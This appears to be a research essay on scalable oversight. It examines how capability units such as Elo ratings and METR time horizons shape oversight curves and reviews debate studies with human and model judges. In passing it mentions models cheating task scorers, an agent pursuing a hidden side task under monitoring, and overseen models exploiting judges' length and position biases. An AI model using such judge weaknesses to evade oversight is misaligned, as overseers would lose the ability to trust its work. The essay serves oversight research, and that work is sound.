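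A better human baseline would make the crossing point much earlier. Suppose people with proper incentives would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, and do no better than measured on one-minute tasks. They would lose about 0.25 per doubling of task length. Opus 4.5's lead would last only about five doublings, and its crossing point would fall to 35.9 minutes. The order of the models would also change. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max crosses at 440 minutes with the measured baseline, far behind Opus 4.5, but at 39.4 minutes with the stronger baseline, slightly ahead of it.

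The crossing point shows whether a person or a model would do a given job more reliably, which matters for oversight. But finding it requires success rates from motivated people on long tasks, which is the data METR has least of.

### Whose hours, and on what work?

The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had contractors and regular maintainers fix real problems in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A fix that takes a maintainer half an hour would take a contractor two and a half to nine hours. The models did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who knows the project.

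A maintainer who checks a model's work on their own project may thus be far more capable at that work than anyone METR timed. An outside reviewer who has spent only ten minutes with a new project may be less capable than the timed contractors. "One hour of human work" would mean different things for these two judges.

Equal ratios of human time don't always mean equal increases in difficulty for models either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that the relationship was close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks of very different lengths were about equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from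 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which human time only weakly predicted model success on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

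Results from inside companies fit that expectation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success on OpenAI's and Google's internal work with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam got the extrapolated horizons by converting the models' general ratings into hours, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is big enough that the real difference could still be large.

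### Time to do and time to check

A judge's time budget can't be placed directly on METR's scale, although both are in minutes and hours. METR's hours measure how long a task takes to do, while the judge's budget limits how long they may spend checking work that somebody else has done. Checking may take a few seconds or longer than the work itself, depending on the task. A model with an eight-hour horizon is therefore not necessarily 48 times, or 5.6 doublings, above a judge who has ten minutes.

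Suppose a model attempts the eight-hour task of making the trading program 30 times faster without changing anything else it does. It submits 100 versions, 50 of them correct, and a judge has ten minutes to check each. Running and timing a version takes perhaps two minutes and shows whether it is too slow, but a fast version that gives wrong results in rare cases could take hours to catch. If the judge accepts every correct version and rejects every slow one, but misses all the rare errors, the number of wrong versions accepted depends on how many of the 50 wrong ones are fast.

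| | 45 slow, 5 with rare errors | 5 slow, 45 with rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed versions caught | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Verdicts that are right | 95% | 55% |
| Accepted versions that are correct | 91% | 53% |

The judge, the time budget, the task's length and the model's success rate are the same in both columns. On an uncorrected task rating, the judge would be about 510 points above the model in the first case and 35 points above it in the second. The second case seems more worrying for strong models, because developers can train a model to meet any target that a quick test measures, leaving only the flaws that the test misses.

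The model's horizon can also distort the judge's score. A model with a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 1 solves 89% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, so a judge who accepts every solution unread is right at those same rates. An experiment should show judges equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions at every task length, or at least report accuracy on correct and flawed solutions separately.

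To connect the two kinds of time, experimenters would have to measure checking directly. They could give people finished solutions whose correctness is already known, assign time limits at random, and record how often the verdicts are right. For each time limit $m$, they could then fit a curve like METR's:

$$P(\text{right verdict}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\ln k_m - \ln t)}}$$

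The first $1/2$ is what a guesser would score when half of the solutions are correct. As before, $t$ is the time the task takes to do, $\gamma$ is a slope, and $k_m$ is the task length at which a judge with $m$ minutes is right 75% of the time, midway between guessing and certainty. One could call $k_m$ the judge's checking horizon. If judges with ten minutes had a checking horizon of two hours, they would be two doublings below the eight-hour model instead of 5.6. If their horizon were 20 minutes, they would be about 4.6 doublings below.

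This only works if longer tasks are also harder to check, and the trading program suggests they may not be. The experimenters could find out by plotting verdict accuracy against task length, much as Nguyen and Fithian did for the models' difficulties. If the points were widely scattered, each task would need two lengths, one for doing it and one for checking it. The solutions should also come from several models, because a strong model's mistakes may take longer to find than a weak model's on the same task.

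METR already has much of the material. Its tasks come with scoring programs and many recorded attempts by models, although people still have to review runs in which a model may have cheated the scorer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes a related experiment in which an AI agent worked on one of the usual tasks while sometimes pursuing a side task, and another model reviewed the agent's actions and tried to detect the side task. Detection depended on the relative strength of the two models. Repeating this with human reviewers, under a time limit, would give some of the missing measurements.

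Tasks without a scoring program would be harder to include. In one part of the November update, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. To measure how long it takes to check such arguments, experimenters would first need experts to agree on the right scores, which would also take human hours.

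## Does the choice of unit change the shape of an oversight curve?

Task ratings, benchmark indices and human hours often rank two judges in the same order but give different distances between them. An oversight curve gets its shape from those distances, so changing the unit can change the shape even when the results stay the same.

Suppose a judge has a task rating of 1000 with one minute per judgment and gains 100 points with each doubling of time. The model the judge oversees has a rating of 1400. By the Elo formula, the judge succeeds 9% of the time with one minute, 15% with two, 24% with four, 36% with eight and 50% with sixteen.

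### One set of results on four axes

Three of the axes are minutes, the logarithm of minutes, and the judge's task rating. For the fourth, a general rating, we assume that five hypothetical AI judges produced the same five results and that one general point is worth half a task point. Their general ratings then run from 1000 to 1800 in steps of 200. The task rating has a floor of 1000 for judges with general ratings below 1000 and a ceiling of 1400 for those above 1800.

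The table gives the rise in success, in percentage points, for one step along each axis.

| Part of the curve | Per extra minute | Per doubling of time, or per 100 task points | Per 100 general points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% to 15% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 15% to 24% | 4.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 24% to 36% | 3.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 36% to 50% | 1.8 | 14.0 | 7.0 |

Plotted against minutes, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, so extra time seems to bring diminishing returns. Plotted against the logarithm of time, it steepens throughout, and returns seem to increase. The task rating gives the same shape as log time, because in this example it is a linear function of log time. If the gains continued past sixteen minutes, the log-time curve would start to flatten there, reaching 64% at 32 minutes and 76% at 64. The curve in minutes has no turning point at sixteen, but it would have one somewhere if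 the judge gained more than 120 points per doubling of time, because it would then steepen at first.

When plotted against general rating, the curve has two plateaus, at 9% for judges below 1000 and at 50% for judges above 1800, with a sharp corner where each begins. Both plateaus disappear when the axis is task rating, because all the judges below 1000 fall on a single point and all those above 1800 fall on another.

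The point where oversight appears to collapse can also depend on the unit. On the chart in minutes, success holds up fairly well as the time limit shrinks from sixteen minutes, then drops quickly over the last few. On the task-rating axis, success falls fastest near even odds and levels off as the judge gets weaker. A researcher with the first chart might warn against very short time limits, while one with the second might conclude that most of the loss comes early in the judge's decline.

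### What survives relabelling

Let $f(x)$ be the success rate of a judge with ability $x$, and suppose that it rises smoothly with ability. Now relabel the axis with a new unit $u = \varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is any smooth function that always rises. The relabelled curve is

$$h(u) = f(\varphi^{-1}(u))$$

If one judge has a higher $u$ than another, that judge also has a higher $x$, and therefore a higher success rate. Order and direction survive. The slope of the new curve, however, is

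$$h'(u) = \frac{f'(x)}{\varphi'(x)}$$

and $\varphi'(x)$ can be any positive number at any point. Stretching the axis where the curve is steep makes it shallow, and squeezing it where the curve is shallow makes it steep. In particular, choosing $\varphi = f$ gives $h(u) = u$, a straight line. In the example, this means labelling the five judges 9, 15, 24, 36 and 50 instead of by their minutes. Any rising curve $k$ that covers the same range of success rates is available too, by choosing $\varphi = k^{-1} \circ f$. Straightness, curvature and the location of a bend therefore belong to the curve and the unit together.

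Some features of a curve remain under any change of unit that keeps the points in the same order. If success rises with time and then falls, as it did for the relevance judges who did best at 25 to 30 seconds, the curve still has a peak. Two curves that cross still cross, and at the same success rate. A stretch that is exactly flat stays flat, though its width can change. A true jump, with no success rates in between, remains a jump. But results from five or ten judges aren't enough to distinguish a jump from a steep slope, and a change of unit can make a steep slope gentle.

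The choice of unit doesn't affect theories that assume only an ordering. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* requires that accuracy rise with capability and that the judge be less capable than at least one of the two consultants. Neither assumption needs a unit, but these assumptions alone can't predict how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap widens.

Simulations support the idea that changing the scale does not change the rank order. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) compared an ability scale that has a maximum with the usual unlimited one. The correlations between estimated and true ranks were 0.8307 and 0.8299. When the simulated test takers became more able but the test stayed the same, the number of distinct ability estimates in the top fifth fell from about 370 to 113 on both scales, because people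 who answer everything correctly have identical records. An oversight experiment has the same problem if several judges reach the maximum score, and no choice of scale can then distinguish them.

Comparisons of averages are less safe than comparisons of individuals. Suppose two judges in group A have four minutes each, while in group B one has a minute and the other has nine. Group B has more time on average (five minutes against four), but group A has the higher average task rating (1200 against about 1158). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) addresses the same problem in surveys, where relabelling the answers can reverse the sign of a regression result. It proposes calculating the smallest departure from equal steps between answers that would overturn a finding. Oversight researchers could calculate a similar figure for their curves. In the invented data, the log-time curve becomes straight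 if the fourth doubling of time counts for 2.3 times as much ability as the first. Readers could then decide whether steps that uneven are plausible.

The horizontal distance between two curves also depends on the unit. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy at every level of ability, that remains true in any unit that keeps the judges in the same order. But debate may be equivalent to 100 extra points of ability for every judge in one unit and not in another. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) proves that if two cumulative distributions, which are curves that rise from 0 to 100%, don't cross, some increasing relabelling of the horizontal axis makes them the same curve shifted sideways. Oversight curves that cover the full range have the same mathematical form, so if debate is better at every level of ability, there is a unit in which it helps every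 judge by the same number of points.

### When a single gap is enough

Plotting an oversight curve against the gap between overseer and model assumes that the success rate depends only on that gap. In the example, this is true of task ratings. A judge rated 100 points below a model succeeds 36% of the time, whether their ratings are 1000 and 1100 or 1300 and 1400.

Being one minute short of the time needed for an even match doesn't always give the same success rate. The judge needs sixteen minutes to match the model rated 1400, and with fifteen succeeds 49% of the time. Against a model rated 1100, the judge needs two minutes, and with one succeeds 36% of the time. Equal ratios of time do give equal success rates, and having half the time needed for an even match gives 36% in every case. Taking logarithms turns that ratio into a difference, which is a good reason to use log time here.

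General ratings work only under a condition on the slopes. Suppose task ratings rise with general ratings in straight lines, with slope $m_G$ for judges and $m_H$ for overseen models, and let $a_G$ and $a_H$ be the lines' heights at a general rating of zero. A judge with general rating $g$ oversees a model that is $\Delta$ general points stronger. Their task ratings are

$$E_G = a_G + m_G\,g \qquad E_H = a_H + m_H\,(g + \Delta)$$

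and subtracting the first from the second gives the task gap:

$$E_H - E_G = (a_H - a_G) + (m_H - m_G)\,g + m_H\,\Delta$$

The middle term contains the judge's own level and vanishes only if the slopes are equal. Otherwise, the same general gap gives different success rates for weak and strong pairs. In the next table, the model is always 400 general points ahead, and the constants make the weakest pair evenly matched.

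| Judges' slope, models' slope | Judge 1000, model 1400 | Judge 1200, model 1600 | Judge 1400, model 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 50% | 64% | 76% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 50% | 36% | 24% |

The judge's and the models' slopes differ in all four oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied. In a single match at a fixed general gap, the judge's chances should therefore improve as both sides get stronger in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and get worse in Backdoor Code, the only game where the models' slope is steeper. The success rates calculated for a 400-point gap apply only to a particular starting level. A chart of success against the general gap needs a separate line for each level of judge, or at least a label giving the level shown. Even if the slopes were equal, success would depend on the gap alone only between the floor and the ceiling.

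Comparing chains of overseers across games requires both the task gap and the general gap. Engels and colleagues point out that if the task gap between the first judge and the final model stays the same, a wider general gap makes the chain more likely to succeed. In two games where both slopes are 1 and the final model is 300 task points ahead, a direct match gives the judge a 15% chance. By their formula, the best chain succeeds 18% of the time if the general gap is 500 points and 76% of the time if it is 1,000 points. With the 1,000-point gap, a model with the same general rating as the first judge is 700 task points weaker than that judge, so each link in the chain is easy.

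Researchers can test whether a single gap is enough to predict success. METR ran a version of this test when it compared how well different curves predict models' success on software tasks. Its standard method gives each model its own slope, so the chance of success depends on that slope as well as on the gap between the model's horizon and the task's length. In a version where all models share one slope, only the gap matters, and this version predicted results on left-out groups of tasks better than any alternative METR tried. This is encouraging for log time as a unit, at least for doing tasks. No one has run the equivalent test on people judging models' work.

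### The essay against capability axes

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) makes a broader argument about charts of AI progress, which plot capability against time. The argument also applies to oversight curves, because they use the same capability measures on the horizontal axis.

Any such chart relies on two links, one from the score to the trait that the test measures, and another from that trait to what people care about. A ranking stays correct even if both links are fairly loose, but distances stay correct only if both are almost exact. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but speed is only loosely related to football ability, so equal gains in speed needn't produce equal gains in football ability. Similarly, a general index measures how well models answer benchmark questions, while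 an oversight study is concerned with how well they mislead a judge or catch another model doing so.

The spacing of models on the Epoch index depends on the link function, the curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. With a logistic curve and a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, so they fit the data almost equally well. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because even replacing the index with plain ranks leaves a similar picture (the correlation is about 0.97). That seems right for a trend across some 200 models, but in an oversight study with five or six judges, moving one judge along the scale can create a bend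 in the curve.

Lewis worries more about the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve apart from being shifted or stretched. If AI progress slowed while benchmark designers built tests that separate models more and more finely, the finer tests could turn small improvements into large jumps in score and hide the slowdown. The index distinguishes this case from steady progress only because it assumes a common curve. Methods such as Mokken scaling, which Jo and Wilson also list among the alternatives for AI evaluation, drop the assumption, but they recover only the order of the models and not the distances between them, which an oversight curve needs.

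Some evidence supports this concern. By the essay's rough calculation, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that newer models are good at. The index also shows progress speeding up in 2024. Lewis suggests that the new benchmarks may have produced some of that acceleration, but admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, since real acceleration could look the same. If Lewis's suspicion is correct, an oversight curve plotted against the index could have a bend near the 2024 models that is unrelated to oversight.

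METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, but according to the essay, they may not provide independent support. METR's tasks come mainly from a set of very short actions and a set of longer projects. The trend steepens at a score of about 25%, roughly where models finish the first set and start on the second. If the longer projects separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up at that point.

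The essay's objection to taking hours as a direct measure of capability is easier to check. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a log scale, the gain is about 1.3 doublings, which is large but believable.

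Lewis suspects that human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, so an exponential rise in horizons may correspond to roughly steady progress in ability. A standard psychometric model of response times, which Jo and Wilson describe, gives this some support. It predicts the logarithm of a person's time from the person's speed and the question's demands.

Converting between the index and the horizon shows how much is at stake. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted this relation between a model's capability $C$ and its horizon:

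$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. This puts o1-mini 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in capability units, but only 15% of the way in the time units that the formula gives. If a judge's success fell in a straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when plotted against capability, then plotting it against time would put more than half of the fall in the first 15% of the distance and spread the rest over the remaining 85%. Epoch AI accepts that other quantities may not be linear in its index. Its example is the horizon, which doubled with about every five index points when the index was launched.

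### Do winning odds and working hours escape the problem?

An earlier post, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, makes much the same criticism of benchmark scores but exempts Elo ratings and time horizons. On a test of 300 mathematics problems, a jump of 20 percentage points could come from a general improvement or from one new skill that 60 similar problems require, so the size of the jump has no fixed meaning. Hours of human work and the odds of winning a game have a meaning outside the test, so people can use them without first agreeing on what capability is.

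Lewis concedes much of this for contests. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. Lewis's remaining objection is that most work isn't a contest. An AI model that beats another in 99.9% of programming matches isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming. That objection is weaker for oversight, because researchers want to know whether the judge catches the model. A task rating from an oversight game describes that directly, although it still has to carry over to real supervision.

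Hours may have a connection to odds as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a toy model in which a task draws $n_T$ random numbers, one for the difficulty of each small step, and the AI model draws $n_M$ numbers from the same distribution. The AI model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Each of the $n_M + n_T$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, so

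$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n_M}{n_M + n_T}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. If $n_T$ is proportional to the task's length, doubling a model's horizon doubles its odds on every task, which adds 120 Elo points. The proposal predicts a slope of 1 in METR's formula. The fitted slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, close enough to make the proposal plausible. For METR's human testers the slope was 0.56, so a doubling adds about 67 points. Their weak incentives on long tasks may explain part of the difference. On these figures, though, a doubling of time corresponds to different numbers of Elo points for people and models, which is awkward for a unit meant to cover both.

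Choosing a unit that has a meaning doesn't settle the shape of the curve either. In a reply to the proposal, Toby Ord argues that Bradley-Terry strength is the natural unit and that Elo only adds arbitrary constants and a logarithm, so steady progress in Elo points is really exponential progress. In the invented example, the judge's strength at the five time limits is 1, 1.8, 3.2, 5.6 and 10, and the model's is 10. Each extra unit of strength adds 7.7 percentage points of success at first and only 3.2 by the end. The same curve gets steeper when plotted against Elo points, which also express winning odds, so whether returns appear to be increasing depends on which of the two units is used.

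A reader of the LessWrong copy, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objected that taking the logarithm of METR's horizons produces straight lines. Lewis answered that a convenient plot doesn't show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. This seems correct, but an oversight curve doesn't need a true measure of capability, only a unit in which equal gaps give equal chances of success. Elo points have this property when the rating model fits, while strengths have it only when compared as ratios. The only remaining choices are the zero point and the step size. Because the fit can be tested, this is a better reason to prefer Elo points than an intuition about how much smarter one model is than another.

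Minutes are still useful for other questions, such as how much an employer who pays judges by the hour gains from another minute of their time. The diminishing returns on that chart are real, but they are returns to paid time, not to ability.

### The vertical axis

Changing the unit used for success can also change the curve's shape. In log-odds, the five results in the example form a straight line against task rating because the Elo formula defines ratings that way. If researchers fit the ratings to the same results they plot, much of that straightness comes from the formula. The straight line against log time is more informative, because the formula doesn't require the judge to gain 100 points with every doubling of time.

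The choice of vertical unit can also change which judge benefits most from debate. Suppose debate adds 100 task points at every time limit. A judge with one minute improves from 9% to 15% success, and a judge with eight minutes improves from 36% to 50%. The eight-minute judge gains more percentage points (14 against 6), but the one-minute judge gains more in proportion (66% against 39%). Both gain the same amount in log-odds.

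Guessing can also change the curve's shape. If the example were a two-answer test and the success rates were the chances of knowing the answer, accuracy would run from 55% to 75%. Subtracting the 50% that guessers get would lower the curve without changing its curvature. Taking log-odds of the uncorrected accuracy would change the curvature, and the four doublings of time would add 21, 32, 46 and 60 Elo points instead of 100 each.

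A plateau at chance level is also easy to mistake for robust oversight. Engels and colleagues note that their Debate curve levels off near 50%, the chance level, as the gap widens. They calculate a 51.7% success rate for a 400-point gap, which is only 1.7 percentage points above chance.

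## Does a judge's score predict how well it oversees?

An oversight curve treats judges with the same score as interchangeable. If a person and a model have the same score, but debate corrects one and misleads the other, a curve fitted to models can't predict how well people would oversee. Measuring capability in a different unit would not solve this. A few debate studies let us compare judges with similar scores, first among models and then between models and people.

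### Five pairs of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports results for five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The debater writes a solution to a task as the proposer, then acts as the critic, deciding whether that solution is right and arguing for its view. The judge reads everything and accepts or rejects the solution. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Three pairs worked on 976 programming problems, and two on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids.

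Most of the solutions were right, so a judge could do well by accepting everything. The researchers therefore used a score called macro-F1. For right solutions, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, $FP$ the number of wrong ones it accepts, and $FN$ the number of right ones it rejects. A second F1 score does the same for wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. In the first pair below, a judge who accepted everything would be correct 74% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 42%.

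Each model also attempted the tasks alone, which gives a solve rate, the kind of result that general ratings summarize. The critic's advantage is its macro-F1 at telling right solutions from wrong ones, minus the judge's macro-F1 when it sees only the solution. The values here are calculated from the published error rates.

| Debater and judge | Solve rates | Gap in solve rate | Critic's advantage | Gain from debate over consultancy |
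|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | 8.5 | +19 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | 8.7 | −6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | 13.2 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | 31.7 | +12 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | 50.0 | +16 | +14.0 |

The first two pairs have nearly the same gap in solve rate, but debate added 14.0 points in one and 1.4 in the other. The gaps are still similar when the solve rates are converted to Elo points, at 70 and 65. The third pair has the widest gap of the code pairs and gained nothing. The two puzzle pairs have much wider gaps and gained a lot, but they also worked on a different and harder kind of task, so the gap may not be the reason.

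Solve rates are a poor predictor of how well a judge oversees here because judges check solutions, which is a different skill from writing them. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight on its own, yet it judged 76% of the proposed solutions correctly without hearing any argument and 92% after a debate, the best result of the five judges. gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its problems and judged about 83% of solutions correctly, whether it heard a debate or saw only the solution.

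The critic's advantage is a better predictor because a judge can learn from a critic only if the critic notices something the judge would miss. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was worse than the judge it was supposed to help. The researchers call this deficit slight, although it is about six points based on their error rates. They also tried a more obvious predictor, how much better a debater is at checking solutions than at producing them. All the debaters were better at checking, including those in the two pairs where debate made no difference.

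The researchers also gave the first pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself. The gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored about the same as the weaker one after debate (83.7% against 83.3%) but much higher after consultancy (80.5% against 69.2%), so it needed a critic less.

Changing the instructions had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example of its own. Without those passages, the weaker Qwen judge scored 77.4% after consultancy and the gain from debate halved to 7.3 points, although the model and its solve rate were the same. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse, partly because it gave more verdicts in a form the software couldn't read. A model's score as a judge therefore applies only to a particular prompt, much as a person's score applies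 only to a particular time limit.

### Judges who don't check

A more knowledgeable critic doesn't help a judge that doesn't examine the criticism. The researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' correct verdicts and record whether each judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program on an example. In the three pairs that gained from debate, the judges had done so in 78% to 100% of cases. When a critic was added, gpt-oss-20B's rate of checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of testing them.

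In one debate, the proposer's program printed the wrong answer when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Their evidence can't separate the effects of these two conditions, because both failed in the same two pairs. An easy way to separate them would be to give gpt-oss-20B the transcripts of the first Qwen pair, whose critic was much better, and see whether it still fails to check the claims.

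They also warn that five pairs are enough to support a hypothesis but not to establish a law. The critic's advantage separates the pairs that gained from those that didn't, but it doesn't predict the size of the gain. Of the three pairs that gained, the one with the smallest advantage gained the most, though the margins of error are wide enough for this to be chance. The study also can't rule out a gain of three to five points in the other two pairs. A single AI reviewer assessed the judges' behaviour, and no person has checked its work.

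### People and eight model judges

Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human decisions from five experiments, using two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. However, the rise in accuracy was measured in only 92 people, who each judged one debate. Of these, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

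Their final accuracy of 57.6% can't be distinguished from chance, because with 92 judgments the margin of error is about ten percentage points. They also started unusually low. Two other groups read debates and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant. The average gain across the three groups is about ten points. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but it raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

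The eight model judges gave mixed results. The table lists the six for which Carro and colleagues report exact figures in their main results. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, but not significantly.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change in percentage points | Change in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | +114 |
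| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | +103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | −11 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 | −21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 | +90 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | −184 |

Among the models, only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The most useful comparison is between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. They read almost exactly the same debates, and their accuracy was within half a percentage point beforehand but more than 11 points apart afterward. A scale based on accuracy before the debate would have given them almost the same position.

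The unit again affects how large the contrast between people and models looks. In percentage points, people gained about three times as much as GPT-5.2 and five times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. In Elo points, the three gains are similar, because a judge who starts at 93% has only seven percentage points left to gain. The title of Carro and colleagues' paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is too sweeping, because the weaker models include these two, which also gained.

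### How Carro and colleagues placed their judges

Carro and colleagues gauged their judges' capability by expertise, leaderboard position and pre-debate accuracy. They preferred leaderboards to hiding a text from the judge because a superhuman system would probably surpass its judge in many abilities at once, including persuasion.

Of the three, only accuracy before the debate measures people and models in the same unit, and it has a floor. Someone who has vaguely heard of quantum computers and someone who never has may both score 50%, so the test can't show how far below the debater either of them is. Carro and colleagues don't report the debater's own accuracy because, they argue, defending a false claim takes skills other than knowing the answer. That leaves the upper end of the gap unmeasured on this task. They also wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have experts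 in each field check them.

Carro and colleagues' rough ranking puts people and the small open-source models furthest below the debater. Yet debate helped the people and badly misled Gemma, one of the small models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debater is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater to learn from it, and the small models too weak to follow its arguments. The people don't fit this theory well, since they have one of the widest gaps and still improved. The researchers call their interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the gap deliberately, and they add that people and models differ in more than capability.

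### Ability, belief or manner of judging?

Starting accuracy explains part of the difference. The models' training data probably included the facts, so a debate added little for them, whereas most people had something to learn. In an older experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), neither kind of judge could know the answers, because the questions were about QuALITY stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked genuine quotations.

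| Correct answers | People | Model judge (GPT-4-Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| After consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| After debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate added 28 percentage points for both people and the model, which suggests that people and models can benefit similarly when what they lack is information. The match depends on the unit, though, since the gains are 276 Elo points for people and 214 for the model. Khan and colleagues also selected their human judges, training 30 and keeping the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. These judges had weeks of practice, while the participants in Carro and colleagues' study judged a single debate. "Human judge", like "model judge", therefore doesn't refer to a fixed point on the scale.

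Prior belief may matter too. Carro and colleagues first asked people for their general view of a topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the wrong view, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the right view. To imitate this in models, they instructed each judge to hold either the right or the wrong general view, which lowered the average accuracy of the five proprietary models before the debate to between 50% and 54%.

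The models then started about level with people, and some gained about as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant increases, while the other three hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's starting average combined 97% accuracy when it was told to hold the right view with 3.5% when it was told to hold the wrong one. Accuracy differed much less between people with the right and wrong views, and people were much less confident. The instructions told models to answer sincerely from the assigned view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that doesn't change its answer may be following the first part of that instruction, so its behavior is weak evidence of how it would treat a belief of its own.

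Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a different effect of assigned beliefs. They recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With ordinary instructions, model judges scored 69.8% after debate, but they scored 78.5% when told to play people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. The nearly equal scores therefore don't reveal a fixed level of ability, since changing the models' instructions was enough to separate them. An earlier study that used only a model as judge, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), warns that such a judge may not reproduce human judgment where prior beliefs matter.

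People and models also judge in different ways. When Khan and colleagues showed both the same transcripts, people were underconfident and the model was overconfident. The 65% of human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. The model's confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy. The model sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet remained more than 98% sure. It also favoured longer arguments, so the researchers imposed strict word limits. An overseen model could exploit biases like these without getting better at the task, and a rating based on accuracy under word limits wouldn't reveal the weakness.

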